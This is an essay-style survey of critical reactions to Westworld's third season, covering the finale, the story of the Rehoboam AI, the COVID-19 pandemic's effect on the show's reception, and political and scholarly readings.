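Several critics found the finale unoriginal. Salon (2020) compared its revelations to *The Matrix* and its last shot, of Caleb and Maeve watching the city, to *Fight Club*. Wrong Questions compared Caleb's decision to the final choice in *Deus Ex*, a computer game then twenty years old, and found that both his options, safety and freedom, felt meaningless because the season had done too little to make its world convincing. The A.V. Club's reviewer said that eight episodes had led to the conclusion that people and robots should be able to choose their fates, a point science fiction had been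 making for a century or more.

That conclusion is certainly old, but it can still follow from a new problem. In *The Matrix*, machines keep people in a simulation that they can recognise as false once they leave it. But everything in Caleb's life is real, including the jobs he doesn't get, and he has no other world to wake up in. The finale makes little use of this difference when it reduces the problem to keeping or deleting Rehoboam.

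Jezebel's *Westworld's Season Finale Was a Sweet Release From Itself* criticized the story as so dense that it made no sense even after Maeve explained Dolores's purpose. The A.V. Club's reviewer liked the discovery that Serac was repeating Rehoboam's words, but thought the writers did nothing interesting with it. The discovery comes so late that no one has time to ask Serac when he stopped making decisions, or whether he ever disagreed with Rehoboam.

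Ben Travers of IndieWire made the strongest case that the change of subject hurt the series. He argued after the finale that the season had dropped the park, the maze and most of the moral questions, and no longer let its characters question the nature of their reality. In the first season, viewers had to decide whether it was wrong to hurt a host, which the guests considered harmless fun. By the third, the audience already accepts Dolores and Maeve as people, and the plot depends on what they can do to Serac.

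This loss follows partly from the idea of Rehoboam, which shifts attention from the hosts' minds to human lives. But the season had material for both. Wrong Questions described the story of the host in Charlotte Hale's body as the best, because she has to work out how much of the real Charlotte she has become. It also criticized the season for waiting until the middle of a fight, half an hour before the end, to have Dolores reveal that Delos built all the other hosts from her. Maeve has just accused Dolores of wanting a world of copies, and the answer raises the question of whether Maeve is a copy too, but the fight goes on.

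The A.V. Club's review of "Passed Pawn" pointed to a moral question that the season kept. It recalled the 1975 film *Doc Savage: The Man of Bronze*, in which the hero sends the defeated villain to a hospital where doctors rewire his brain to make him good, an outcome the film presents as a triumph. "Passed Pawn" shows a similar procedure from the patient's perspective, and the reviewer credited the episode with at least showing awareness of why it might be wrong. Reconditioning therefore extends the show's earlier question about hosts to humans.

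### The first weeks of the pandemic

The World Health Organization declared COVID-19 a pandemic on 11 March 2020, the day Berman's review appeared and four days before the premiere. By the second episode, many viewers were under stay-at-home orders. Production had begun in April 2019, so the writers could not have planned for the pandemic, but it changed how some scenes looked. Wrong Questions described the streets in one car chase as so empty that the city might have been in lockdown. The finale's riots, which the production had modelled on Hong Kong, reached American viewers just after protests against lockdowns in several states. Collins (2020), who reviewed the finale for Rolling Stone and had mixed feelings about the season, called its desperate world "a bit too close for comfort right now".

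It is hard to know whether the pandemic helped or harmed the season's reception. More people were at home on Sunday evenings, yet the live audience fell by 14% between the first and second episodes. It might have fallen further in a normal spring. Critics also liked the later episodes less, but they had many reasons unrelated to the virus.

The season's coincidence with the pandemic gave viewers a real case to compare with Serac's. Governments were restricting almost everyone's movements, partly because of forecasts of how many people would otherwise die. Like Wisconsin's dropout warnings, these forecasts would look wrong if people acted on them and prevented the predicted harm. But governments had to announce and defend the restrictions, and scientists could dispute the forecasts in public. The pandemic therefore showed that a society can accept severe limits for the sake of safety without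 a hidden ruler, though it also showed how quickly people begin to resent those limits.

### Political and scholarly readings

Critics who discussed the season's politics mostly saw an attack on capitalism. Berman joked that the robots were "anti-capitalists, sort of", and Wrong Questions argued that what separates hosts from humans is mainly an economic decision to treat hosts as disposable. Barría-Rodríguez, the scholar who interpreted Rehoboam through conservative political thought, was more interested in Serac's fear of disorder. Both readings leave out that Serac is a private owner who has largely replaced the job market with a central plan, which gives critics of capitalism and defenders of free markets alike a reason to object.

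In *Westworld, Seasons 2-3*, a review for the journal of the Science Fiction Research Association, Faucheux (2021) wrote that she had needed to watch the two seasons twice more to appreciate their "genius". Her partner had sworn never to watch the show again after the third season. She guessed that the two of them represented a fair average of fans' reactions, and recommended overlooking the show's glaring faults for what is unique about it. Reviewers who wrote overnight had no time to rewatch the season. But her experience also supports their complaints, because a story that needs three viewings is not told very clearly.

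In *Review of Westworld, season 4*, written for the same journal, Meinecke (2023) observed that the seven-year jump after the finale gave the series "an almost blank slate". The jump let the writers reshuffle the characters and their loyalties, but it also skipped most of the years when people would have had to find work, run cities and choose leaders without Rehoboam. Viewers would have learned most from those years about whether Caleb was right to delete the machine.
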